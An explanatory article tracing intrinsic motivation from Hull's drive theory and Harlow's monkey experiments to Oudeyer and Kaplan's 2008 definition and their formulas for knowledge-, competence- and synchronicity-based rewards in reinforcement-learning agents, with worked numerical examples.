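# Intrinsic motivation in artificial agents: Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, and how information-theoretic drives differ from reward-based ones

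## What psychologists and engineers meant by motivation and reward

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing an activity because it is satisfying in itself. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have borrowed the term for artificial agents, meaning robots and programs that sense their surroundings and choose actions. They wanted machines that would explore and acquire skills without an engineer setting each task. They proposed many quantities for such a machine to increase, such as the speed at which its predictions improve or the influence its actions have on what its sensors pick up next. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan observed that their colleagues had built models of intrinsic motivation ad hoc and that no unified definition seemed to exist.

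Psychologists had not settled on one definition either, but they were arguing against the same theory. The term is easiest to understand by starting with that theory.

### Hull's drives and Harlow's monkeys

In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull traced all behaviour back to a few bodily deficits. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, list the four needs he started from: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An unmet need produces a drive, an aroused state that energises the animal, and whatever behaviour lowers the drive becomes more likely the next time. The lowering of the drive is the reward. (Writers on artificial agents now use "drive" much more loosely, for any quantity that an agent's behaviour tends to raise or lower. A drive in Hull's sense is always a deficit to reduce.)

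Hull could greatly extend this short list through secondary reinforcement. If a light regularly comes on before food arrives, the light itself becomes rewarding, and an animal will work to turn it on. But the effect wears off unless food still sometimes follows the light.

Several experiments fitted the theory badly. Henry Nissen reported in 1930 that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze, which ought to raise arousal, not lower it. Robert Butler found in 1953 that rhesus monkeys would learn to tell objects apart when the only reward was a chance to look around. In the best-known case, in 1950, Harry Harlow and two colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complex mechanical puzzle to unlatch, with no food, water or other reward for succeeding. Barto (2012) recounts in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the monkeys kept at it for many hours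 and learned to open the puzzle without error. Harlow's group concluded that monkeys have a strong and persistent "manipulation drive". Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) note in *Beyond Reinforcement* that in primate studies from 1950, including Harlow's, external rewards could disrupt this sort of activity.

The phrase "intrinsic motivation" dates from the same work, though accounts differ on which paper introduced it. In *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (2014), Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues credit the joint paper on the manipulation drive, while Ryan and colleagues credit a report that Harlow published alone in 1950. The solo report seems the better choice because its title includes the words "intrinsically motivated".

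Hull's defenders replied that novelty makes animals anxious, and that exploring is rewarding because it relieves the anxiety. But the obvious way to deal with a frightening object is to stay away from it, and when experimenters frightened animals, the animals generally explored less. Another reply was that exploring had become a secondary reward because it had often led to food. But young animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that connection, and the behaviour does not fade when no food follows, as a secondary reward should. As a last resort, psychologists added to Hull's list of drives, proposing drives to explore, to explore visually, to be active and to avoid boredom, alongside Harlow's drive to manipulate.

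Robert White (1959) objected to the lengthened list of drives, arguing in *Motivation reconsidered* that the new ones shared so little with hunger that the word "drive" would lose its meaning. Later textbook authors ranked the paper among the most influential ever published on motivation. As Barto explains White's reasoning, exploration does not relieve a deficit in any body tissue. Eating ends in a definite act that satisfies hunger, whereas interest in a new object tapers off. An exploring animal also often seeks out the novelty that arouses it, so an increase in the supposed drive can act as the reward. On Hull's scheme, the reward should instead be the state in which the urge to explore has gone, but that state looks a lot like boredom, which is not a plausible goal of exploration.

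White proposed that exploration, manipulation and general activity all express one tendency. He called its aim competence, meaning effective interaction with the environment, and the motive itself effectance, "an intrinsic need to deal with the environment". Its satisfaction comes from producing effects and getting better at producing them. White largely accepted Hull's account of hunger and thirst, but he wrote that effectance "regularly occupies the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis", that is, when the body has no urgent need.

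White described what the motive is for, but someone building a machine also needs to know which features of a situation trigger it, and how strongly. Barto finds the psychological literature less helpful on this question, and considers Daniel Berlyne, who pointed to properties such as novelty, surprise and complexity, the psychologist with the most to offer.

### Doing something for its own sake

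Oudeyer and Kaplan started from a definition by Ryan and Deci, two later psychologists in White's tradition. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as the "doing of an activity for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable ...". Extrinsic motivation is acting to attain an outcome separable from the activity.

In their example, a student who does homework because he fears what his parents will do otherwise is extrinsically motivated. So is a student who does it because she believes it will help in the career she has chosen. Nobody is pushing her, and she may work gladly, but she values the homework for what it leads to. Only a student who does it out of curiosity and interest is intrinsically motivated. Intrinsic therefore does not mean "coming from inside the person", a confusion that Oudeyer and Kaplan also found in the robotics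 literature.

Ryan and Deci acknowledge that psychologists have defined intrinsic motivation in two ways, each a response to a different theory. B. F. Skinner held that behaviour depends on rewards separate from the behaviour itself, so his critics defined intrinsically motivated activities as those that are rewarding in themselves, and studied what makes a task interesting. Critics of Hull, who held that behaviour depends on bodily drives, defined the same activities as those that satisfy innate psychological needs, and studied those needs. Ryan and Deci favour this second approach and name three needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness to other people. They also stress that intrinsic motivation exists between a person and a task, since the same puzzle can absorb one person and bore another.

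In 1971, Deci measured intrinsic motivation by how long people kept working on spatial puzzles when they had no reason to except interest. Participants attended three sessions, and in the middle of the first and third the experimenter left them alone for a while with more puzzles, magazines and other things to do. In the second session, one group received a dollar for each puzzle solved. When the payments stopped, this group spent much less free time on the puzzles than it had at the start, while the unpaid group showed a smaller drop. With only 24 participants, the difference was marginal. Deci, Ryan and a colleague later pooled many such experiments and reported the same undermining effect for nearly every kind of tangible reward that people expect in return for performance, though Ryan and Deci also describe the question as hotly debated. If they are right, rewarding people for an interesting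 task can weaken the motivation they already had instead of adding to it.

### States, actions and a rule for handing out numbers

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which most of the work on artificial intrinsic motivation has its roots, an agent learns by trial and error, and its rewards add up. At each time step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that links states to actions, and the agent learns by changing its policy to get larger rewards. The reward function determines the rewards. In its general form, it assigns a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) to each combination of a state *s*, an action *a* and the next state *s′*.

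What the agent maximises is the sum of rewards it can expect over the future, not the next one. Usually the designer discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the sum is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Suppose a robot stands at one end of a corridor of five squares, with a charger on the fifth. It can step left or right. The reward is 1 for stepping onto the charger, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. A policy of always stepping right reaches the charger on the fourth step, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted sum is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A policy that takes two extra steps gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The agent can discover by trial which policy is better, even though the first three steps bring no reward. Chance usually affects the outcome, so the agent compares averages over possible futures, which is why the sum is called "expected".

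The engineer decides what earns the robot a reward, such as recharging or fetching parcels. The mathematics does not determine this choice, since any bounded function from states (or from states, actions and next states) to numbers makes a well-posed problem. Barto, who helped to found reinforcement learning, points out that its theorists take the reward signal as given. He considers this an advantage because the same methods can serve very different purposes, but it also means that the standard theory leaves out most of what a psychologist would call motivation.

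Hull's theory fits fairly easily into this scheme. Let *d*(*s*) be the robot's energy deficit in state *s*, and let the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* be *d*(*s*) − *d*(*s′*). If the battery goes from 40 per cent to 70 per cent, the deficit falls from 60 to 30 and the reward is 30. Designers of artificial agents have often based rewards on fuel, power or temperature in a similar way. Secondary reinforcement also has a counterpart. Many reinforcement-learning agents learn to predict the future sum of rewards from each state, and a rise in the prediction then strengthens the preceding action just as a reward would. In the corridor, the robot learns to predict high reward from the fourth square because the charger is next to it.

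The dispute over exploration can be described in the same terms. Hull's defenders were in effect claiming that exploring is not part of the animal's reward function, and that the animal values it only because it predicts food. White and Berlyne held that exploring is rewarding in itself. Neither side denied that exploring helps animals survive, but they disagreed about whether each animal has to learn its value.

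In diagrams of reinforcement learning, the "agent" stands for the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and the environment includes everything else, even the rest of its own body and brain. The diagrams usually show reward arriving from the environment, but Barto warns against concluding that every reward is external, like a coin or a biscuit. In an animal, the nervous system produces the reward signal.

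### Measuring information in bits

Many of the quantities that researchers have proposed as intrinsic motivation come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse communication. Two of its measures are enough for most purposes.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is on average. If *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

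A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the amount of information someone gains on average by seeing how it lands. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because the result is certain. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits because the result is usually what one expected. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

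$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Here *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. Suppose an agent presses the left or right side of a button, each half of the time, and the lamp on that side lights. Before the press is known, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp lights, the same as for a fair coin toss. Once the press is known, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information between press and lamp is 1 bit. If the wiring fails and the lamps light at random, knowing the press doesn't help predict the lamp, and the mutual information is 0. If the wrong lamp lights one time in ten, whichever side the agent presses, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

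The mutual information depends on how the agent presses the button as well as on the wiring. If the agent always presses left, the left lamp lights every time, so there is no uncertainty about the lamp to reduce and the mutual information is 0, even though the button works perfectly. The largest value that any pattern of pressing could achieve is the channel capacity, which is the basis of the measure called empowerment. What the lamps stand for has no effect. If the left lamp announced food and the right one an electric shock, the mutual information would be the same.

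### The same algorithm for every reward

Suppose the engineer replaces the corridor robot's reward for reaching the charger with a reward for visiting squares where its predictions about its sensor readings are most uncertain. The robot will behave quite differently, and an observer might call it curious, but its learning algorithm will be the same. Barto starts from the premise that a learning process works the same way whichever kind of reward it receives, so the builder of an intrinsically motivated agent only has to specify how the agent generates the reward signal. Jürgen Schmidhuber had made the same point about artificial curiosity in 1991, when he wrote that it needed no separate learning system.

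In the reinforcement-learning version of Oudeyer and Kaplan's scheme, the robot generates its own reward from a measure of how interesting a situation is, and it can pursue this reward together with other kinds. An information measure is therefore one way to define the reward function, so an agent does not have to choose between information and reward.

This makes Ryan and Deci's definition hard to apply to artificial agents. They ask whether a person acts for the activity or for an outcome separable from it. But a robot that crosses the corridor for the charger and a robot that crosses it for uncertain readings are both raising a sum of numbers. Both are extrinsically motivated if that sum is a separable outcome, or intrinsically motivated if it is a satisfaction inherent in the activity. Barto concedes that a formal distinction between the two kinds of motivation is elusive. If any quantity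 an agent maximises can be called a reward, we still need a way to tell which rewards, if any, are intrinsic.

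## Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition and their list of drives

Over two papers, Oudeyer and Kaplan developed a proposal to sort rewards by how an agent computes them. In *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007), they translated psychologists' theories into reinforcement learning terms, judged them "not operational and even sometimes inconsistent", and drew up a typology of formulas that a robot could use instead. The 2008 paper builds on that typology and adds a definition. According to a footnote, the new part is a concept taken from Berlyne, the psychologist who had tried to identify what makes something worth exploring.

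### Intrinsic does not mean internal

Oudeyer and Kaplan complained that writers on robots and reinforcement learning sometimes used "intrinsic" as a synonym for "internal", and "extrinsic" for "external". In their terms, a motivation is internal if the organism produces the reward, whatever the reward may be, and external if the reward comes from outside, for example from other people. Ryan and Deci's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is different. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) says that intrinsic and extrinsic refer to the "why of the action", while internal and external refer to where the reward is.

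To separate the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction from the internal/external one, Oudeyer and Kaplan classified Ryan and Deci's three homework cases by both. Fear of punishment by parents is extrinsic and external. The hope of a good job is also extrinsic, but it is internal because nobody is making the child work. Enjoyment of the problem itself is intrinsic and internal. Equating intrinsic with internal would group the child who hopes for a good job with the child who enjoys maths, although only the second does the maths for its own sake.

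In Oudeyer and Kaplan's scheme, the robot works out for itself how interesting a situation is, so every intrinsic reward is also internal. They give no example of a motivation that is both intrinsic and external, and their scheme seems to leave no room for one. But they don't count every internal reward as intrinsic. For example, they exclude a reward that a robot generates for itself when its battery is full.

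Motives are often mixed. A child may do his homework partly for the grade and partly out of interest. Or he may dislike cycling but cycle to the tennis court because he loves tennis. His motivation to cycle is then both internal and extrinsic, since he cycles for the sake of an activity he values for itself.

Oudeyer and Kaplan defended Ryan and Deci's distinction against this confusion but chose not to build on it. Citing their 2007 paper, they remark that it can be circular to separate the two kinds of motivation by asking whether an activity is a means to something else. Their worry can be reconstructed with an example. Suppose a child does maths because he enjoys it. A sceptic could say that enjoyment is the outcome he is after, so maths is a means to it. We could reply that enjoyment is part of the activity and a good grade is separable from it, but we would already have to know which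 satisfactions belong to an activity, and the definition was supposed to specify that.

### Berlyne's collative variables

Psychologists had offered several accounts of what makes an activity interesting. Leon Festinger argued in 1957 that people try to reduce dissonance, a clash between what they think and what they perceive, and Jerome Kagan later made a similar case for reducing uncertainty. Critics pointed out that people also seek uncertainty. J. McVicker Hunt, Berlyne and others answered that people prefer situations that are neither wholly familiar nor wholly new. White, Deci and Ryan, and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi (who studied the absorbed state he called "flow") emphasized control and challenge instead. Oudeyer and Kaplan saw no consensus among these groups, but thought that a non-circular account Berlyne published in 1965 could unite them.

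Berlyne accepted that many properties of a stimulus affect exploration, including its brightness, colour, pitch and past association with food or pain, but he thought the most important were novelty, change, surprisingness, incongruity, complexity, ambiguity and indistinctness. He called these collative because each depends on collating, or comparing, pieces of information. A lamp's novelty, unlike its colour, depends on what an animal has seen before, and its surprisingness depends on what the animal expected. The comparison can also be between things present at the same time, as when one part of a picture does not fit the rest.

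Berlyne thought information theory could describe all these properties. An ambiguous shape leaves the observer uncertain because some information is missing. A surprising shape creates a discrepancy between the information the observer expects and the information it perceives. The probabilities are subjective, so the same shape can surprise one animal and bore another.

He classed conditions that involve organs other than the sense organs and the nervous system, such as hunger, thirst, pain and sexual excitement, as sources of extrinsic motivation. Extrinsic motivation can also lead to exploration, as when someone looks for information to solve a practical problem. Intrinsic motivation, by contrast, depends mainly on the collative properties of the surroundings.

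This anatomical boundary is of little use to a roboticist, because a robot has no stomach and its controller learns about the battery the same way it learns about the room, through a sensor signal. Oudeyer and Kaplan kept Berlyne's idea of comparison but replaced the anatomical boundary with a condition about what signals mean.

### The 2008 definition, clause by clause

According to Oudeyer and Kaplan, an activity or situation is intrinsically motivating for an autonomous entity only if its interest depends primarily on a "comparison of information from different stimuli", and this comparison is independent of what the stimuli mean.

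Oudeyer and Kaplan use "stimuli" broadly to include input from physical sensors and from internal "software" sensors, so imagined situations count. The agent may compare what it perceives now with what it remembers, or compare several parts of a scene perceived at once. A reward for bright light doesn't meet this part of the definition, because a single sensor reading determines the reward. They require only that interest depend "primarily" on comparison, so other factors may also influence it, but they don't say how much.

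The definition's requirement of comparison would not exclude hunger by itself, because a robot built on Hull's principle, which is rewarded when its energy deficit falls, also compares a present reading with a past one. The condition about meaning is needed to exclude it.

Under that condition, only the "intrinsic mathematical structure of the values of stimuli" may affect the measure. A measure does not qualify if it depends on a channel carrying energy, temperature or colour. We can test for this by imagining that an engineer swaps two of the robot's cables, so that the battery reading arrives where the sound level used to, and vice versa. A robot rewarded for surprise will have to relearn what to expect, but will then pursue surprises as before. The Hullian robot will look for noise when it should be looking for a charger, because its formula depends on one particular channel carrying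 the battery reading. This matches Oudeyer and Kaplan's own classification. Their typical intrinsic motivation is a search for surprising situations, "whatever they are", and their typical non-intrinsic one is a search for food or water to keep the body's metabolism in balance.

Entropy and mutual information pass an even stricter test. They depend only on probabilities, so they stay the same even if every value on every channel is renamed. Several formulas on Oudeyer and Kaplan's list lack this property because they use the distance between predicted and actual readings, which depends on units. If an engineer records temperature in thousandths of a degree, errors in predicting temperature will outweigh all the others. Such a formula still doesn't use the fact that the channel carries temperature. But the definition covers Oudeyer and Kaplan's own list only if their requirement that information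 be "understood in an information theoretic perspective" is read loosely.

Oudeyer and Kaplan do not define the remaining phrase, "autonomous entity". In practice, it makes interest relative to an agent, so a corridor that one robot has fully learned may still interest a newly arrived robot. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), which calls the 2008 definition "broadly accepted", makes this relativity explicit by listing what the usual models share: they do not depend on meaning, they are universal and independent of any task, and an agent can compute them from its own perspective. None of this settles whether a thermostat is autonomous, so it is hard to see what "autonomous" excludes.

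### Drives based on knowledge

To apply the definition, Oudeyer and Kaplan treat the robot's experience as a stream of sensor and motor values. For an event *e*ₖ at time *t*, each measure of interest produces a number *r*(*e*ₖ, *t*), which they call an internally generated reward. They present reinforcement learning as one possible architecture for using these numbers, but they write every measure on the list as a reward, including those taken directly from information theory. A later survey, *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, describes the typology as based on the formal definition of the reward. In this scheme, information-theoretic and reward-based drives can differ only in whether the agent computes the reward from information measures or in some other way.

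The formula includes *t* because the same event can be worth less on its tenth occurrence than on its first. Oudeyer and Kaplan call a motivation adaptive when a situation becomes more or less interesting as the agent learns. Their knowledge-based drives, which compare what happens with what the agent knows or expects, are typically adaptive.

The simplest of these uses the robot's estimate *P*(*e*ₖ, *t*) of how probable an event is. They call it uncertainty motivation:

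$$r(e_k,t) = C\,\bigl(1 - P(e_k,t)\bigr)$$

*C* is a constant that sets the scale, and rarer events earn larger rewards. An event with a probability of one in ten earns 0.9*C*, and an event with a probability of one in a hundred earns 0.99*C*. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe the reward as inversely proportional to the probability, but a truly inverse rule would make the second reward ten times the first.

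Information gain motivation is meant to capture the pleasure of learning:

$$r(e_k,t) = C\,\bigl(H(E,t) - H(E,t+1)\bigr)$$

Here *H*(*E*, *t*) is the entropy of the robot's estimated distribution over all possible events, and *H*(*E*, *t*+1) is the entropy after it has observed *e*ₖ and updated the estimate. The reward is the drop in entropy. (They use natural logarithms, which only changes the units, so bits will do.)

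The problem with this formula is that it can penalize a robot for correcting a wrong estimate. Suppose that after a few tosses of a fair coin, the robot estimates that heads comes up nine times in ten. The entropy of that estimate is about 0.47 bits. After watching more tosses, the robot works out that the coin is fair, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. Its rewards over those tosses add up to *C*(0.47 − 1), or −0.53*C*. If it had started with the right estimate and a freak run of heads had led it to the wrong one, it would have earned 0.53*C*.

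The formula fails because it measures how unpredictable the robot believes the coin to be, whereas learning reduces the robot's uncertainty about which kind of coin it is. Suppose the robot initially thinks the coin is equally likely to be biased or fair. It then has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin's type, and enough tosses will bring that close to 0 whichever is true, so a reward for this reduction would be positive in both cases. Another repair is to reward the size of the change from the old estimate to the new one. This is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is about 0.74 bits for the robot that discovers the coin is fair. However, this method rewards any change in the estimate, including a mistaken one.

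Unfamiliar events make the problem worse. Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot typically starts with no list of possible events and adds each new kind as it encounters it. If its first nine events are all of one kind, its entropy is 0. If the tenth is of a new kind, the estimated probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy rises to 0.47 bits. The drive was meant to model the joy of learning, but here it penalises a discovery. Oudeyer and Kaplan warn that information gain can be intractable when the possible readings form a continuous range, but they don't mention that it can have the wrong sign.

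Many robots don't estimate whole distributions. They use a predictor, such as a neural network, that makes one guess about what will happen next. The error is the distance between the guess *ẽ*ₖ and the event itself, and predictive novelty motivation rewards the error directly:

$$E_r(t) = \lVert \tilde{e}_k(t+1) - e_k(t+1)\rVert, \qquad r = C \cdot E_r(t)$$

If the robot predicts that a ball will stop after 30 centimetres and it stops after 50, the error is 20 and the reward is 20*C*. The reward is proportional to the prediction error. This works well as long as the errors come from ignorance, but dice rolls stay unpredictable however much the robot learns, so a robot with this drive has no reason to stop rolling them.

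One remedy, suggested by Berlyne's idea that intermediate novelty is preferred, is to make the reward highest when the error is near some middle value. The engineer then has to choose that value by intuition, and Oudeyer and Kaplan doubt that one value could suit every situation a robot meets. The other remedy is to reward learning progress, the fall in error over time, which they had already tried on a robot.

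They also turn the novelty formula upside down:

$$r = \frac{C}{E_r(t)}$$

Now the reward is largest when the robot predicts well, so it will favour what it already knows. Oudeyer and Kaplan call this familiarity motivation and say it would be sound to regard it as intrinsic, even though it will typically not make an agent explore. It would be hard to exclude under their definition, because the formula, like the one for novelty, compares an expectation with an event regardless of what either means. Psychologists had generally used "intrinsic motivation" for whatever makes organisms explore, but under the 2008 definition an intrinsically motivated robot may either seek surprises or keep facing a white wall because it is predictable.

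Familiarity is also easy to confuse with learning progress. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes maximising prediction progress as minimising prediction errors, but a robot driven only to minimise errors can go straight to the wall. A robot driven to make progress has to find something it predicts badly and can learn to predict better.

Empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could transmit to its own later sensor readings, is the oddest of the knowledge-based drives. When Oudeyer and Kaplan review the psychology, they describe White's effectance and later theories of competence as concerned with how much control people have over objects, other people and themselves. Empowerment looks like a measure of that control. They classed it as knowledge-based because its formula uses probability distributions, as information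 gain does. But they also say that knowledge-based drives compare predicted readings with actual ones, and an agent can calculate its empowerment without making that comparison. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) distinguishes empowerment from earlier models such as learning progress for a similar reason, calling those models "processual" because they compare past information with new.

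### Drives based on competence

Empowerment could not simply move to the competence-based class, because Oudeyer and Kaplan reserve that class for agents that set themselves goals. A goal *g*ₖ is any configuration of sensor and motor values that the robot tries to bring about, such as having its gripper closed around a block. The robot acts on two time scales. On the slower one it picks a goal. On the faster one a "know-how" module plans the movements and learns from experience, until the robot succeeds or runs out of time. A motivation module then compares the goal with the result, and the robot gets its reward only at that point:

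$$l_a(g_k,t_g) = \lVert \tilde{g}_k(t_g) - g_k(t_g)\rVert$$

Their measure of competence, *l*ₐ, is the distance by which the robot missed its goal, so a large value means poor performance. Rewarding *l*ₐ itself gives what they call a motivation for maximising incompetence, in which the robot prefers the goals it is worst at, including impossible ones.

Competence progress motivation rewards improvement:

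$$r = C\,\bigl(l_a(g_k,t_g-\theta) - l_a(g_k,t_g)\bigr)$$

The time *t*g − θ is the last time the robot tried the same goal. If it missed a target by 50 centimetres then and by 20 now, the reward is 30*C*. The reward is zero once the robot hits the target every time, and also if it always misses by the same distance. Because the formula excludes both extremes without the engineer having to define a zone of suitable difficulty, Oudeyer and Kaplan offer it as a model of Csikszentmihalyi's flow. Since a single attempt can succeed or fail by luck, they suggest comparing averages over several attempts.

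Here too, how interesting a goal is depends on how the attempts to reach it are going, regardless of what the goal is. Oudeyer and Kaplan insist on separating competence from knowledge, because being able to predict a situation may have little to do with being able to change it. An astronomer, for example, can predict an eclipse but can't change it. A robot could even use trial and error to pursue goals it sets for itself, without making any explicit predictions.

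At the time, roboticists had built very few such systems. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) finds that self-determination theory, the psychological work that grew out of Deci and Ryan's research, still largely lacks precise computational models. The paper distinguishes four facets of competence and looks for formulas to match each one, so competence probably involves more than getting better at goals one has chosen.

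### Drives based on the present moment

The drives in the third class, which Oudeyer and Kaplan call morphological, need neither memory nor goals. They compare the values of several channels at the same time. Oudeyer and Kaplan's example is synchronicity motivation, which makes a situation interesting when many channels vary together. Clapping might be interesting to a robot with this drive, because the motor commands, the sight of its hands and the noise all vary together.

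The formula starts from a normalised distance between two channels, *X* and *Y*:

$$d(X,Y) = \frac{H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)}{H(X,Y)}, \qquad s(X,Y) = \frac{C}{d(X,Y)}$$

*H*(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of the two channels together. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about each channel when the other is known, so *d* is the fraction of the total uncertainty that the channels do not share. The synchronicity *s* is high when this fraction is small, and the robot's reward is proportional to the sum of *s* over pairs of channels in a recent period.

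In the earlier example of the two-sided button and its lamps, suppose the robot presses each side half of the time. If the lamps light at random, *d* is 1 and *s* is *C*. If the wrong lamp lights one time in ten, each channel leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, and their joint entropy is about 1.47 bits. The distance *d* then falls to 0.64, and *s* rises to about 1.57*C*. If the right lamp always lights, *d* is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The same happens when a channel is compared with itself, which the double sum as printed does not exclude. A programmer would have to leave out those pairs and cap *s*.

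Oudeyer and Kaplan say that morphological drives typically lead to fixed motivation. With fixed motivation, a robot gets the same reward from pressing a reliable button the ten-thousandth time as it did the first time.

### Whether meaning comes back in with the sensors

None of these formulas depends on what the channels represent, but the designer has to choose which channels to use. Oudeyer and Kaplan leave a lot of freedom in that choice. A channel can be as simple as the colour of a pixel or as elaborate as a detector that reports whether a face is in view or who is speaking. The motivation can also use only some of the robot's channels. If an engineer chooses the face detector because of what it detects and applies the novelty formula to it alone, the robot will be interested only in unexpected faces, even though the formula doesn't refer to faces.

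The same trick comes close to reproducing hunger. If the engineer applies the familiarity formula to the battery gauge alone, the robot gets the most reward where the gauge is easiest to predict. It may well settle on its charger, where the reading stays at 100 per cent, and an observer would probably conclude that it preferred a full battery. But a gauge stuck at 0 is just as predictable, so if a backup supply kept the computer running, an empty battery would be equally rewarding. To make the robot prefer 100 to 0, the engineer would have to write into the formula that high readings on this channel are good, which the definition forbids. The choice of sensors can therefore determine what a robot takes an interest in, but that choice alone can't determine which readings it should prefer. Because the definition restricts the formula and not the designer's purposes, "independent of semantics"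 is a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

Weber (2008), in *How do we approach intrinsic motivation computationally*, a short commentary on the 2007 typology, points out that reinforcement learning relies on high-level descriptions of a situation that it cannot extract from raw sensory data. Unsupervised learning, which finds structure in data without rewards or labels, can produce such descriptions but does not specify how to act. Weber notes that the two kinds of learning could help each other, because an exploring agent collects richer data and its progress in making sense of that data can serve as the reward. He welcomes the typology as a list of equations that extend the traditional idea of a reward function, and suggests adding the goals of unsupervised learning to it. If a robot learned its own high-level descriptions and used them as its channels, fewer of the engineer's ideas about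 what matters would enter the formula through the sensors. Weber also contrasts "external rewards such as food" with intrinsic motivations, which is close to the mix-up that Oudeyer and Kaplan had complained of.

The battery gauge gives a signal from the agent's own body, and Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) count such signals as stimuli. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, they interpret a stimulus in the 2008 definition as the output of any system inside or outside the agent, including bodily variables such as temperature, hunger and thirst. They still call hunger an internal but extrinsic motivation when it makes an agent look for food. The published version of the survey (Aubret et al., 2023) keeps the bodily variables but drops the example of looking for food.

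The two statements are compatible. An agent that is curious about when it will next get hungry treats hunger as one more signal to predict, so its curiosity is intrinsic. Eating to stop being hungry is different because it depends on hunger being undesirable. This reading also agrees with Oudeyer and Kaplan's remark that a channel may carry any physical or internal variable of the robot.

*Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) draws the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic motivations closer to Berlyne's. Extrinsic motivations depend on measuring material resources in the body or the environment, and they fade when the animal obtains the resource and return when it runs short. The main group of intrinsic motivations depends on measuring knowledge and skills elsewhere in the brain, or in a robot's controller. This excludes hunger without referring to meaning. It also seems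 to exclude synchronicity, which measures neither what a robot knows nor what it can do.

Aubret and colleagues add another contrast, which causes similar trouble. They say that an extrinsic reward comes from a static function in the environment that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) similarly treat extrinsic reward as a fixed function of state and action, and count a reward as intrinsic when it depends on the agent's policy. Novelty and competence progress fit Aubret and colleagues' contrast because both rewards change as the agent learns. Synchronicity does not fit it, because the robot computes this reward from a recent stretch of readings by a rule that never changes. Although the robot computes the reward for itself, the reward has the fixed character that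 these writers associate with extrinsic reward. The definitions also disagree in the opposite direction. Moreno-Bote and colleagues count a reward for varying one's actions as intrinsic because it depends on the policy, although an agent can compute it from its own action probabilities without comparing any stimuli.

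## A robot rewarded for learning progress

Learning progress is an easier case for most of these definitions. The robot computes the reward by comparing its past prediction errors with its present ones, and the reward disappears once there is nothing left to learn. Researchers first tried a simpler reward, the prediction error itself, but found that it could trap an agent.

### Prediction error and noise

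In 1990, Schmidhuber designed an agent with two neural networks. One predicted what the agent would sense next. The other, the controller, chose the actions and received a reward proportional to the first network's error. As Schmidhuber recalls in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, he assumed that steering the agent toward large prediction errors would improve the predictor. But some errors never shrink, because the events are random, like dice rolls, or too complex for the predictor to learn. The agent can then get stuck pursuing these errors.

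*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall and bounce off unpredictably. Classical mechanics determines the bounce, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it. So "noise" here means anything a particular robot can't learn to predict, even in a world without chance. An earlier paper, *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004), describes an imaginary television that shows only static. A robot rewarded for its prediction errors would stare at the screen for hours.

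Researchers returned to prediction-error rewards in the 2010s, when they combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks and needed a way to explore games that rarely give a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, which Aubret and colleagues use as their example, the player moves between rooms and scores only by finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that explores by varying its actions at random almost never scores, so it has nothing to learn from. A curiosity reward gives it something to learn from before it scores. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) counts work by Bellemare and colleagues in 2016 and Pathak and colleagues in 2017 among these curiosity methods. But a larger network can't predict static any better than a small one, so any method that rewards the raw error still has the fault of the 1990 design.

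Schmidhuber's remedy, in 1991, was to reward the predictor's improvements instead of its errors. In one version, a separate network estimated how reliable the predictions were, and the controller's reward was the change in that estimate. In another, a network learned to predict how much each learning step would change the predictor's output, and the reward was the size of the expected change. Static changes the predictor's output in different directions that cancel out over time, so this network learns to predict little net change and the reward fades. Schmidhuber combined the reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, so the agent could choose actions that brought little progress at first but more later.

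### Comparing errors across unlike situations

To measure progress, a robot has to choose which errors to compare. Comparing its latest errors with the ones just before them works if the robot only does one kind of activity.

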